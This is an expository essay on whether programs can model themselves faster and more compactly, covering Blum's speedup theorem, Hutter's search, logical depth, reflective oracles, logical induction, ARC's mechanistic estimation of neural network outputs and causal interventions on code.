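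Blum proved in 1967 that no computable list of programs for f includes a much faster alternative to every program for f. Hartmanis and Hopcroft sketch the reason. Given any such list, a program Q can try the listed programs in turn within a small amount of memory, and increase the amount until one of them finishes. On large inputs, Q needs at most a constant multiple of the memory that any given program on the list needs. So no program on the list can be much better than Q, although by Blum's speedup theorem some program for f is.

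For the function f above, this limits how often a search can succeed. Let the list consist of every program that a sound proof system can prove to compute f. The Q built from this list has some number, say 5,000, so it needs at least h(n − 5,000) cells on large inputs. The plain method of computing f takes about h(n) cells, and each improvement by r lowers this by at least one level, to h(n − 1), then h(n − 2), and so on. After slightly more than 5,000 improvements, the search would have found a program much better than Q, which is impossible. So a program that accepts only proven replacements can improve itself by r only finitely many times, even though better replacements always exist.

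The missing information can be very small. Van Emde Boas observes that the faster program can store just how many of the first k programs will ever be crossed out, instead of a table or list. It works slowly until that many have been crossed out, then ignores the rest of the first k. If k is 10, the stored number is between 0 and 10, so one of only eleven programs must be right, but there is no general method for finding which one. If the number is too small, the program stops checking too early and can give up to ten wrong outputs.

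The search becomes possible if finitely many wrong answers are acceptable. Blum proved that if every program for a function has a much faster version that is wrong on only finitely many inputs, one procedure can find such versions. A program could therefore find a fast self-model with finitely many errors, but it could not in general compute a point after which the errors stop. If it could, it could correct the earlier answers with a table, which would give the effective speed-up that Blum ruled out.

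### How long the faster program has to be

A faster program that stores the number instead of the table stays short, but it is slow on an initial stretch of inputs, and the length of that stretch is unknown. If it stores the table, it is fast on practically every input, but nobody can predict how long the table will be. Van Emde Boas reports a theorem by C. P. Schnorr that one cannot avoid both problems. For a large enough r, no computable function of the original program bounds both the length of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to be faster.

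For some functions, allowing a faster program to start slowly does not keep it short. Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, proved that for some functions any much faster program may have to be much longer, and that the necessary increase in length grows faster than any computable function. No computable limit, such as 2ⁿ bits for the faster version of an n-bit program, holds for every program that computes such a function. A program for one of these functions therefore couldn't compute how much storage a better self-model would require.

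### Natural problems

Blum constructed his functions only to prove his theorem. Zwirn reports that natural problems are widely believed not to have this kind of speed-up, but nobody has proved this in general. Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, notes that some researchers suspect a slight speed-up for multiplying whole numbers and for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). He counts about 13 algorithms for whole numbers and 18 for matrices. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved that for every identity of the type behind Volker Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, there is a better one.

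Monroe also considers a weaker kind of speed-up, in which the new program must be much faster only on infinitely many inputs, not on almost all of them. His main example is the problem of confirming that a program N, which may guess as it runs, has no way to accept an input x within t steps. Suppose that for every method of solving this problem, there is some pair N and x for which N never accepts x, but the method's running time grows faster than any power of t. Then a better method can store the fact that N never accepts x and answer immediately for that pair. Monroe shows that this supposition is equivalent to an endless series of such improvements for a large family of natural problems. It would also imply that P differs from NP, so proving it would settle the best-known open question in the field.

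Another natural problem has a speed-up of the weaker kind without any unproved assumption. The problem is to decide whether some text fails to match a pattern built with a few operations, including one that repeats a piece twice. For any program that solves it, there is another that uses hardly any memory on infinitely many patterns for which the first uses an exponential amount. Van Emde Boas traces this to a set A that he learned of from Hartmanis. A text belongs to A if it starts with the text of some program x, followed by a separator and anything else, and x either exceeds a certain memory limit or rejects when run on the whole text.

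Let y be a program that accepts exactly the texts in A, and run it on a text that begins with y. If y accepted the text within the limit, the text would not be in A, and if y rejected it within the limit, the text would be in A. Either answer would be wrong, so y must exceed the limit. All texts that begin with y therefore belong to A, and a different program can save memory by accepting them at once. But y can't do the same, because a program that used Kleene's theorem to recognize its own text and accept such inputs at once would stay within the limit, so those inputs would not be in A.

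*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* proves yet another kind of speed-up for a natural task.

That 2016 paper shows that any learning algorithm that does non-trivially well can be turned into one of the same type that runs in less than exponential time. Its comparison with earlier work mentions no unconditional result of this form for the running time of a natural class of problems.

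### Short programs that are fast only in the limit

A long table of memorized answers can pass a test of speed alone, and P's own slow loop can pass if the test is only for shortness. Requiring both still doesn't guarantee that a program contains insight into its problem, because two search methods are short and fast without any.

Leonid Levin's universal search solves problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, and checks every output until one is correct. If a program of l bits finds a solution, and running it and checking its output takes T steps, then Levin's search takes at most

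2ˡ × T

steps. If a 100-bit program could find a factor in a million steps, the search would take at most about 1.3 × 10³⁶. This is hopeless in practice, but the factor 2¹⁰⁰ stays the same as the numbers get larger. Levin's search is therefore as fast as every other method, up to a constant factor that depends on the method. Yet the only part of its text that concerns factors is the check. With a different check, the same text solves a different problem.

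Hutter extended the idea to problems without an easy check, such as computing P's function faster than P does. His program performs three tasks in parallel:

1. The proof search, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. It collects every program q that it can prove computes the same function as P, together with a proven limit b(n) on q's running time.
2. The comparison, also with 10 per cent, computes these limits for the current input and selects the program with the lowest.
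3. The execution, with 80 per cent, runs the selected program for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps until it finishes. It starts with P and switches whenever the comparison finds something better.

Write |q| for the length of q in bits, and likewise for b and for the proof. For every such q, the total time on input n is at most

5 b(n) + d × (steps needed to compute b(n)) + c,

where

d = 40 × 2^(|q| + |b|),
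c = 40 × 2^(|proof| + 1) × O(|proof|²).

The O in the last line hides another constant factor. Neither d nor c depends on n, so for large inputs only the factor of 5 matters, provided b(n) is quick to compute. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The school method takes about 2n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and Strassen's takes a multiple of n^2.81. If an undiscovered method takes a multiple of n² log n steps, and has a proof and a simple time limit, Hutter's program is already within a factor of 5 of it on large enough matrices.

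The constants are enormous. Suppose that the formal proof of P's two-digit rule is 10,000 bits long and its time limit takes 100 bits. Then d is about 10²³⁰, and c is about 10³⁰²⁰ even without the hidden factor. For inputs with up to about 3,000 digits, Hutter's program would run P's loop. Yet it meets the speed criterion, because its running time eventually becomes negligible compared with P's. It is also short, since it consists of P's code and a fixed set of instructions. P could therefore use it as a self-model and pass the test before anyone, including P, had found the two-digit rule.

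A requirement about the limit is therefore too weak by itself. We also have to ask what the self-model can do on inputs of a realistic size with what it has already found. Hutter notes that the proof search can keep its progress from one input to the next, so c is added to the running time only once. After that, the program has the two-digit rule and a proof of it, which is a much better reason to credit it with understanding than the text of the search.

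Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs that nobody can prove correct. He also shows that among the remaining programs, length and speed need not conflict in the limit. Given the shortest program that provably computes the same function as P, his search produces a program that is only a fixed number of bits longer and still has the time bound above, with slightly different constants. Padding makes no difference if the system can prove that the padding is useless. Van Emde Boas pointed out that the resulting program is not provably equivalent to P in the same system, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed the system cannot prove. P could therefore have a self-model that is always right about its outputs without being able to prove that the model is right.

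### Depth, and charging for both length and time

Some objects have short descriptions but take a long time to produce from them. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth to measure this. In one version of the definition, the depth of a text x, with an allowance of s bits, is the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest:

depth(x, s) = min { time(p) : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

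A million patternless digits are shallow because the shortest program for them more or less just prints them. A million zeros are also shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The row that Rule 110 produces after a billion steps from a simple start may well be deep, because its description is short and there is no known shortcut for computing it.

Depth shows how much longer a faster description would have to be. If x has a depth of a trillion steps with an allowance of 1,000 bits, any program that produces x in less time must be more than 1,000 bits longer than the shortest. A program whose output is deep may therefore lack a short and fast self-model because none exists. But the program cannot compute the depth in general, because the definition includes K(x), which is uncomputable.

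Levin's search suggests a way to combine a program's length l and running time T in one number. The search takes up to 2ˡ × T steps to reach the program's answer, and the logarithm of this is l + log₂ T. This sum therefore indicates how long a blind search would take to get the same result. Unlike K(x), the lowest such sum for a text x is computable, because printing x directly sets an upper limit on the sum and one can stop any program once its running time takes it past that limit.

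For a self-model S that answers a query about input n in s(n) steps, the score is

|S| + log₂ s(n),

and lower is better. The following scores are for self-models of P that predict its output, with the interpreter for P's code left out:

| Self-model | n is one billion | n is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| P's own code | 830 | 4,122 |
| Two-digit rule | 665 | 672 |
| Table of outputs up to n | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
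| Hutter's search | over 832 | over 4,124 |

The score excludes the table because of its length and Hutter's search because of its running time. The search's score stays high even once it finds the proof of the two-digit rule, because its running time adds about 10,000 bits, roughly the length of the proof. Searching blindly for a piece of knowledge therefore adds about as many bits to the score as storing it. Each bit of useless padding in a self-model also adds one bit to the score.

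Wasted time counts for much less. A self-model that takes a billion times as long as necessary loses only 30 points, about as many as it would lose for four extra characters of code. For an input of one billion, most of the two-digit rule's advantage over P's code comes from its length, and speed becomes decisive only for much larger inputs. The score also depends on the queries, so "it outputs nothing" is still an excellent self-model for Krumm and Müller's prime machine.

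For Blum's functions, the score restores a best self-model for each input, because only finitely many programs can score below any given number. But no self-model stays the best as inputs grow, because even if a faster one is millions of bits longer, the logarithm of the time it saves eventually exceeds the extra length.

### A learner that comes to look like noise

The forum essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies some of these results to artificial intelligence. A glass box is a learning program whose designers chose every part and can explain it, unlike a trained neural network, whose workings are hard to read. The essay, which its author labels "intuitive speculation", accepts that a short, elegant learning algorithm may exist. But it argues that the algorithm would become extremely complicated as it learned and modified itself, until it looked like noise, so an elegant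 starting point might do little for safety.

Part of the argument is that a fully compressed text looks random because it has no patterns left. This is true of long texts, but an elegant program can be easy to explain, as the two-digit rule is.

The essay also correctly cites Blum's theorem as proof that some series of improvements never end, but the theorem gives little support to the claim about noise. In Hartmanis and Hopcroft's construction, the faster programs get their speed from stored facts, and one number between 0 and k can replace the list of these facts. One commenter describes the stored data as a lookup table that no program can compute, and adds that there is a fastest algorithm among those that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove correct. The claim about a fastest algorithm holds for this function if "fastest" means that no provably correct program is better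 by r. A learner that changes itself only when it has a proof would therefore stop making such gains.

Another comment contains a better example of useful noise. Chaitin's halting probability is the chance that a randomly chosen program stops, and its digits are incompressible. Somebody who knew the first few binary digits could run more and more programs until the share that had stopped reached that number, and use the time taken as a limit. Each further digit would, on average, halve the share of programs that stop only after the limit, so every digit would be useful even though the sequence looks random. But a learner has no general way to obtain these digits, because a program that estimates the probability from below can't determine which digits are final.

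The essay's strongest evidence is Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. One commenter similarly argues that nobody would write "tires are usually black" into the source code of an intelligent program, so the program has to learn such facts, and the result will be complicated because the world is. But the learning algorithm could stay readable, and a program could understand how it learns, by any of the three criteria, without having a short description of everything it has learned.

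Other commenters doubted how much a readable design would achieve. One thought that understanding a program well could rule out particular failures, but might only reveal how it will go wrong. Another expected that programs could keep a clear structure as they became more capable, but noted that very simple systems can behave unpredictably.

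## Probabilistic and average answers about oneself

Most of the obstacles so far arise only when a self-model must give exact answers. A self-model that must output "even" or "odd" fails on the contrarian program, and one that must quickly find an exact later state fails on an irreducible process. Self-prediction is easier if the self-model gives a probability or predicts only the average output over many inputs, although the most general methods are uncomputable or far too slow to use.

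### An oracle that can answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step, including questions that no program could answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define one that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. The programs can also toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1 and some probability of outputting 0. A question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle O is reflective if it follows these rules for every M that is sure to stop with a 0 or a 1:

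- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers "yes";
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose at random.

Let C be a contrarian that queries O on whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if O returns "yes" and 1 if O returns "no". Let q be the probability that O returns "yes", so that C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 1/2, C outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first rule requires q = 1. If q is greater than 1/2, C outputs 1 less than half the time, so the second rule requires q = 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because C then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows O to answer at random.

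Ismael's contradicting box had no correct prediction because only two predictions were possible. If a prediction can be a probability, the values in between are also allowed, and one of them is correct. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable answers exist for all programs at once. In the simplest case, the theorem is that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal.

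There can be more than one solution. If a program asks the same question and outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", q can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore answer differently about this program, and each will be correct about the program when it consults that oracle.

C can learn much more about itself than a single random answer tells it. If it asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4, the answer is always "yes", and for 0.6 it is always "no". If C halves the interval with each question, it can locate the probability to within about a thousandth in ten questions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this method and point out that the random answers stop a program from determining the probability exactly, which a successful contrarian would need to do.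 They also use reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

A reflective oracle also lets Scriven's predictor and chooser both finish their calculations. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano discuss matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs that knew each other's source code could not both predict the other correctly. If they consult a reflective oracle instead of simulating each other, both reach a decision, and each plays heads with probability 1/2. The predictor then knows the chooser's exact probabilities but still wins only half the games.

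### What the oracle costs

No program can compute, even to within 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle O answers "yes" to any given question. Suppose a program R could. Then a program T could run R on the question of whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and output 0 if R's result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T tosses no coins and never consults O, so it outputs 1 either always or never, and O has to answer the question about it with certainty. R's result is then within 1/3 of 1 if O answers "yes" and within 1/3 of 0 if O answers "no", so T outputs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. O's answer is wrong in both cases, so R can't exist.

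Reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem. For a program that may run forever, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output, so its answers don't show whether the program stops. This argument adapts a proof in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016).

Leike and colleagues also found that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that converge on the right probability, but nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is. At stage k, their program considers multiples of 1/2ᵏ as answers to the first k questions, and checks them for consistency by running the program in each question for k steps.

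A reflective oracle therefore can't be a program's self-model. But it shows that a self-referring question can have a correct answer, and that the contradiction in the diagonal argument comes from requiring a definite answer. The contradiction returns if a program computes the oracle's answers itself, as T does, instead of consulting the oracle.

### Prices for unfinished computations

P uses no randomness, so its output on 2¹⁰⁰ is fixed. But a reasoner that hasn't found the two-digit rule can't run the loop that far, so it has good reason to be unsure of the output. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth. The reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

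*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one about betting. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. A separate process proves more sentences every day. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on these prices, and on day n each can run for at most some fixed power of n steps. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

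Let the nth sentence be "P outputs 'even' on input 2ⁿ". These sentences are all true from n = 2 onwards, because the binary form of 2ⁿ ends in 00. They are short, but running P takes 2ⁿ passes, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 100. If a share in the nth sentence still cost 50 cents on day n, a trader could buy one share, wait until a proof made it worth $1, and then buy another. Its profits would grow without limit, so the prices can't stay at 50 cents.

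The general theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … in which a program can write down φₙ in a time polynomial in n:

> the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

The criterion applies to every efficient trader, including one that uses the two-digit rule, so in the long run the prices must be at least as good as that trader's predictions. This holds however long it takes to prove φₙ, and even if nobody gives the reasoner the rule.

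Similar theorems cover the halting problem. For an easily generated sequence of programs that all stop, the price of "the nth program stops" approaches $1, however long the programs run. If every program in the sequence instead provably runs forever, the price approaches $0. If the programs run forever but this can't be proved, Garrabrant and his co-authors prove only that, for any computable limit f(n), the price of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" approaches $0. These theorems don't contradict Turing's result, because the prices may be wrong for a long time first.

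If no efficient trader can find a pattern, prices settle at the frequencies of the outcomes. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This is useful for processes that may have no shortcut, because a self-model that can't predict a particular output can still give a probability that nobody with similar resources could profitably bet against.

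### Sentences about the prices themselves

A logical inductor can also assign prices to sentences about its own prices. Suppose a sentence's price today is 70 cents. The sentence "Today's price is above 60 cents" is then true, and a trader who can see the price would profit from buying this second sentence at a low price. Over time, such trades make the prices of these sentences accurate, except when the price they describe is very close to the threshold they mention. Garrabrant and colleagues require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying at 59.999 cents to selling at 60.

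Requiring traders' orders to change continuously with the price also makes paradoxical sentences manageable. Let χ be "this sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents, χ is true and worth $1, so traders buy it, while at 60 cents it is false, so they sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market could not settle at any price. Traders whose orders change continuously must stop trading at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, their prices approach 50 cents in the long run.

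A contrarian program can be built from such a sentence. Let D run a logical inductor up to day n, look up the price of "D outputs 'even' on input n", and output "even" if that price is below 50 cents and "odd" otherwise. The inductor's price approaches 50 cents, so the inductor can't keep making confident mistakes about D, but its price never helps much in predicting D either. D's output is still definite, and an outsider with enough time to compute the price can determine it by checking whether the price is below 50 cents. The reflective oracle's 1/2 was the actual frequency of a random output, while the price near 50 cents reflects only the traders' inability to exploit the last small difference in price.

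Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors trust their own reasoning. This is compatible with Alexander's result that an idealised machine can't know both its own code and that everything it knows is true, because a logical inductor never becomes certain in the required sense. For any computable f, the day-n price of "there is no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. The price of the unlimited statement, that the axioms are consistent, settles strictly between $0 and $1. The inductor can therefore trust its axioms for proofs of any length one can specify in advance, while remaining uncertain that they are consistent.

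All these guarantees concern the long run and set no day by which the prices will be good. A logical inductor could overprice a false sentence for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on.

The inductor's prices predict sentences before the proof process reaches them, but computing one day's prices may take much longer than running P. The inductor meets the speed criterion only when the run it predicts takes longer than its own calculation. The theorems set no limit on a program's running time, so they cover such runs, but no real computer could come close to finishing one.

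### Averages without trial runs

A question about an average may be easy even if each output is hard to find. The usual method, sampling, is to run the program on random inputs and average the results. If P's inputs are random numbers up to one billion, 10,000 runs take about five trillion passes through the loop and give the share of "even" outputs with a typical error of half a percentage point. The two-digit rule gives the share as almost exactly half, because two random binary digits are equal half the time.

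The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, wants to know whether reasoning of this kind can always replace trial runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the program. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. Suppose a rough structural argument suggests an average output of 0, and somebody then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ because the structural argument provides no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

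The simplest mechanistic method treats the parts of a program as independent, which can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half is true for a quarter of inputs, so multiplying gives 1/16. But both halves use x₂, so the circuit needs only three bits to be 1, and the right answer is 1/8. An explanation that includes the shared input lets us correct the estimate without running the circuit.

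### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling. Write M_θ for a network or other program with parameters θ, and let its input have two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every kind of program M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ, such that

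> E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs for each context. G has to be mechanistic, and it may take at most a constant multiple of the time those runs take. With ε = 0.01, it has about as much time as 10,000 runs take.

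The explanation π is a string of advice. Its length is limited and the context is random so that π can't just be a list of answers. If there were only one average to estimate, π could include it. A random context makes the number of possible questions too large for a short π to hold all the answers.

ARC can't require accuracy for every context c, because c might be the text of an arbitrary program about which π contains no information. G also doesn't have to check that π is true. Some facts about θ may have no short proof, such as the fact that someone picked it from many candidates for its unusual average, and G has to accept these from π without proof.

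The principle has three versions, which differ in where θ comes from. If all the parameters are random, they can go into the context, and no advice is needed. In the worst-case version above, θ can be anything, however awkward, and π can be the most helpful explanation of the permitted length, even if no one could find it. For trained networks, a training program T produces θ from random choices, and an explaining program E uses the same choices to produce π. E's running time may be at most a constant multiple of T's, and G's error is averaged over the random choices.

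ARC asks only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, because some programs have properties with no explanation. For example, a circuit might have 100 input bits, of which only the first 10 affect the output, and by chance output 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but finding the percentage still requires going through the 1,024 cases. If there is time for only 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator does only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure.

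The conjecture goes far beyond the known cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the conjecture implies one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. By 2025, ARC had methods for several random problems, including estimating the share of a sphere that satisfies a list of random linear conditions. It had made only partial progress on a network with two layers of weights, the second of which was trained.

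### Proof as a stricter standard

An estimate of a circuit's average output can be wrong, so one could ask for a proof instead. If the circuit has 100 input bits, running it on every input proves the average but takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. Proving that only 10 of the bits affect the output reduces this to 1,024 runs and gives the same exact average. How much shorter this proof is than running every input measures how much structure the prover has found. Storing the answer doesn't help, because the answer must also be proved.

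A proof has to allow for the worst way unexplained details could combine. If someone understands most of a program but not a hundred small interactions, a short proof may establish only that the average lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Someone making an estimate can instead treat the interactions as independent and expect most of them to cancel out. The estimate will usually be much closer to the truth, but it comes with no guarantee for the particular program.

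### Wide networks with random weights

The 2026 algorithm by Wu and his co-authors makes such estimates for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer holds n numbers, where n is the network's width. To get the next layer, the network multiplies these numbers by an n × n table of weights and replaces every negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. In the study, the weights are random, and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running it on any input.

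It works with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the inputs, whose means are 0, whose variances are 1, and whose other cumulants are 0.
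2. At each multiplication by the weights, it computes the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a polynomial that fits well at the current mean and variance, and computes approximate cumulants for the result.
4. After the last layer, it reports the means.

For example, in a network of width 256, each number in the first layer is a sum of 256 inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with a variance of 2/256. Over random inputs, the sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. Setting negative values to 0 raises the mean to 1/√π, or about 0.56. Each sum in the next layer also has 256 terms. These terms are no longer normal or quite independent, but a sum of so many is still nearly normal, and closer to normal in wider networks. The higher cumulants correct for the remaining deviation from a normal distribution.

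Like Israeli and Goldenfeld's blocks of cells, the cumulants leave out most of the detail and have their own update rule, although the cumulants' rule is approximate. Its accuracy depends on which details are left out. The covariance of two different numbers in a layer shrinks as the layer gets wider, but the variance of a single number doesn't, so using a crude polynomial for the variance causes an error that remains in wide layers. The algorithm therefore treats powers of the same number separately, and for odd K it also tracks one extra total. When Wu and his co-authors removed both corrections, the error no longer fell with width.

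For a fixed number of layers, the squared error of the full algorithm provably falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes about n²/ε² steps, while the algorithm's fastest version takes about n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of the order of 1/n². At a width of 256, the algorithm would need 256 times fewer steps than sampling if the constant factors were equal. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. The error is averaged over random weights, so the proof gives no guarantee for any particular network.

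### Measured error and cost

The networks in the experiments did use ReLU. Wu and colleagues obtained the true averages from about 17 billion trial runs and measured computation in arithmetic operations. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly improved ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

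The advantage is largest for rare events. In another test, a network with random weights output 1 if a certain internal value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 trial runs. For events with a probability of around two in a million, that many runs would usually produce none, so sampling would give an estimate of 0. The algorithm's error was under 30 per cent of the true probability.

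The algorithms need less arithmetic than sampling, but according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they often take longer on an actual computer because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them. Narrow and very deep networks remain open problems even with random weights. The greatest limitation is that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC suspects that advice could specify which cumulants to track and that this advice could be updated at each training step, but it has no algorithm for this yet.

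### When the analyst is the system itself

ARC's work concerns an outside analyst who has a copy of a network. A system could instead contain the network M, the estimator G and the explanation π. As long as M never reads the estimate, little changes, because G still predicts M from the outside. The system must store π, but π is at most a constant times as long as M's parameters.

If M uses the estimate during every run, sampling fails because each trial run would contain its own trial runs, and so on without end. Estimating the average from M's structure avoids this regress, since G doesn't have to run M. But G has to describe a system that includes G, and the theorems about wide random networks don't apply there. It would be simpler to compute the average once and store it. The stored number is reliable if M doesn't change its behaviour in response to it.

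Suppose M's output does depend on g, the estimated share of inputs on which M outputs 1. If M outputs 1 on every input when g is below 1/2, and 0 on every input otherwise, any estimate is wrong by at least 1/2. An outsider could find the true share with a single run, but the system can't state it where M reads the estimate.

If a contrarian program responds less abruptly to the estimate, some estimate is correct. Suppose M outputs 1 on a share 1 − g of its inputs, where g is the estimate. An estimate of 70 per cent then makes the true share 30 per cent, as with Scriven's diner, but an estimate of 50 per cent is correct. M does not need to randomise, because the share of inputs serves as the probability. Whenever the true share changes continuously with the estimate, at least one estimate is correct, for the same reason that a reflective oracle exists.

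ARC's principle avoids the abrupt contrarian because the program is fixed before the explanation is chosen. If the program reverses the estimate that follows from one explanation, a different explanation can describe the reversal, just as M′ could predict P*. A different explanation doesn't help with a system that always reads its current explanation, whatever that is, because the system would read the new one too.

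Another difference is that nobody gives the system its explanation. ARC states a version of the principle for random programs limited to a million steps, in which the estimator receives no advice. Such an estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure, much as Hutter's program searches for proofs.

However, a system that learns may have an advantage in analyzing itself. The version for trained networks needs an explaining program that follows training from the start, and an outsider who receives only the finished weights may be unable to reconstruct what that program would have recorded. A learner could build its explanation as it trains. ARC regards it as a minor drawback if finding an explanation takes as much computation as training the network. It also expects such explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible to people. That would be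 a problem for a human reader, but not for a program that only has to use the explanation to answer questions about itself.

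## Predicting the effects of changes to one's own code

A self-model can predict every output of a program and still fail to predict what a small change to the program would do. The philosopher James Woodward treats questions about the effects of changes as central to explanation. On his account, someone who can explain an outcome can say how it would have differed if something else had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related view of understanding with car mechanics, who can anticipate how a change in one part of an engine will affect the other parts, even in an engine they have never seen. It also describes Stephen Grimm's view that a person who understands a structure has a "mobile" map of it and can work out which values on the map change when another does.

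### Setting a value by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized such questions. He describes a mechanism with one equation for each variable, giving that variable's value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) adds a list of allowed interventions to each model, because people usually care about only some of the possible changes.

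Any program can be written as a causal model of this kind, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which credits the point to Thomas Icard. For P on input n, the equations are

total₀ = 0,
totalᵢ = totalᵢ₋₁ + i, for i from 1 to n,
output = "even" if totalₙ is even, and "odd" otherwise.

Suppose somebody sets the total to 7 after the third pass of a run on 5. The total goes through 0, 1, 3, 7, 11 and 16, and P outputs "even" instead of "odd".

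Setting a value is different from observing it. Someone who observes that a run of P ended with a total of 15 can infer that n was 5. But if they set the final total to 15 in a run where n is 4, n stays 4 and only the output changes.

Editing a line of code is more general than setting a value, because the new equation needn't be a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to any rule that turns old equations into new ones, such as "double whatever this line adds".

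### The criterion

Let E be a class of edits to a program, which can change lines of code or values during a run. For each edit e in E, write Pₑ for the edited program. A self-model S meets the criterion for E if

S(e, n) = Pₑ(n)

for every edit e in E and every input n. As with the speed criterion, one could settle for a stated share of right answers, or ask about something other than the output.

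On its own, this condition is too easy to meet. A program that has its own text can edit a copy and run it on a universal machine. This gives the right answer whenever the edited program stops, but takes no more insight than changing a line to see what happens. So S should also answer in substantially fewer steps than Pₑ takes. The criterion then extends the speed criterion from one program to a family of related programs, and the extra difficulty comes from the variety within that family.

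### Three edits to P

Recall that adding i² instead of i changes none of P's answers, and that starting the total at 1 flips all of them. A third edit makes the loop add i + 1 instead of i. This increases the final total by n, so the answer changes exactly when n is odd. The two-digit rule implies none of this, because it is equally true of programs that react differently to the same edit. For example, let Q be P with a different second line:

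```
total = 0
for i = 1 to n:  total = i × (i + 1) / 2
if total is even, output "even"; otherwise output "odd"
```

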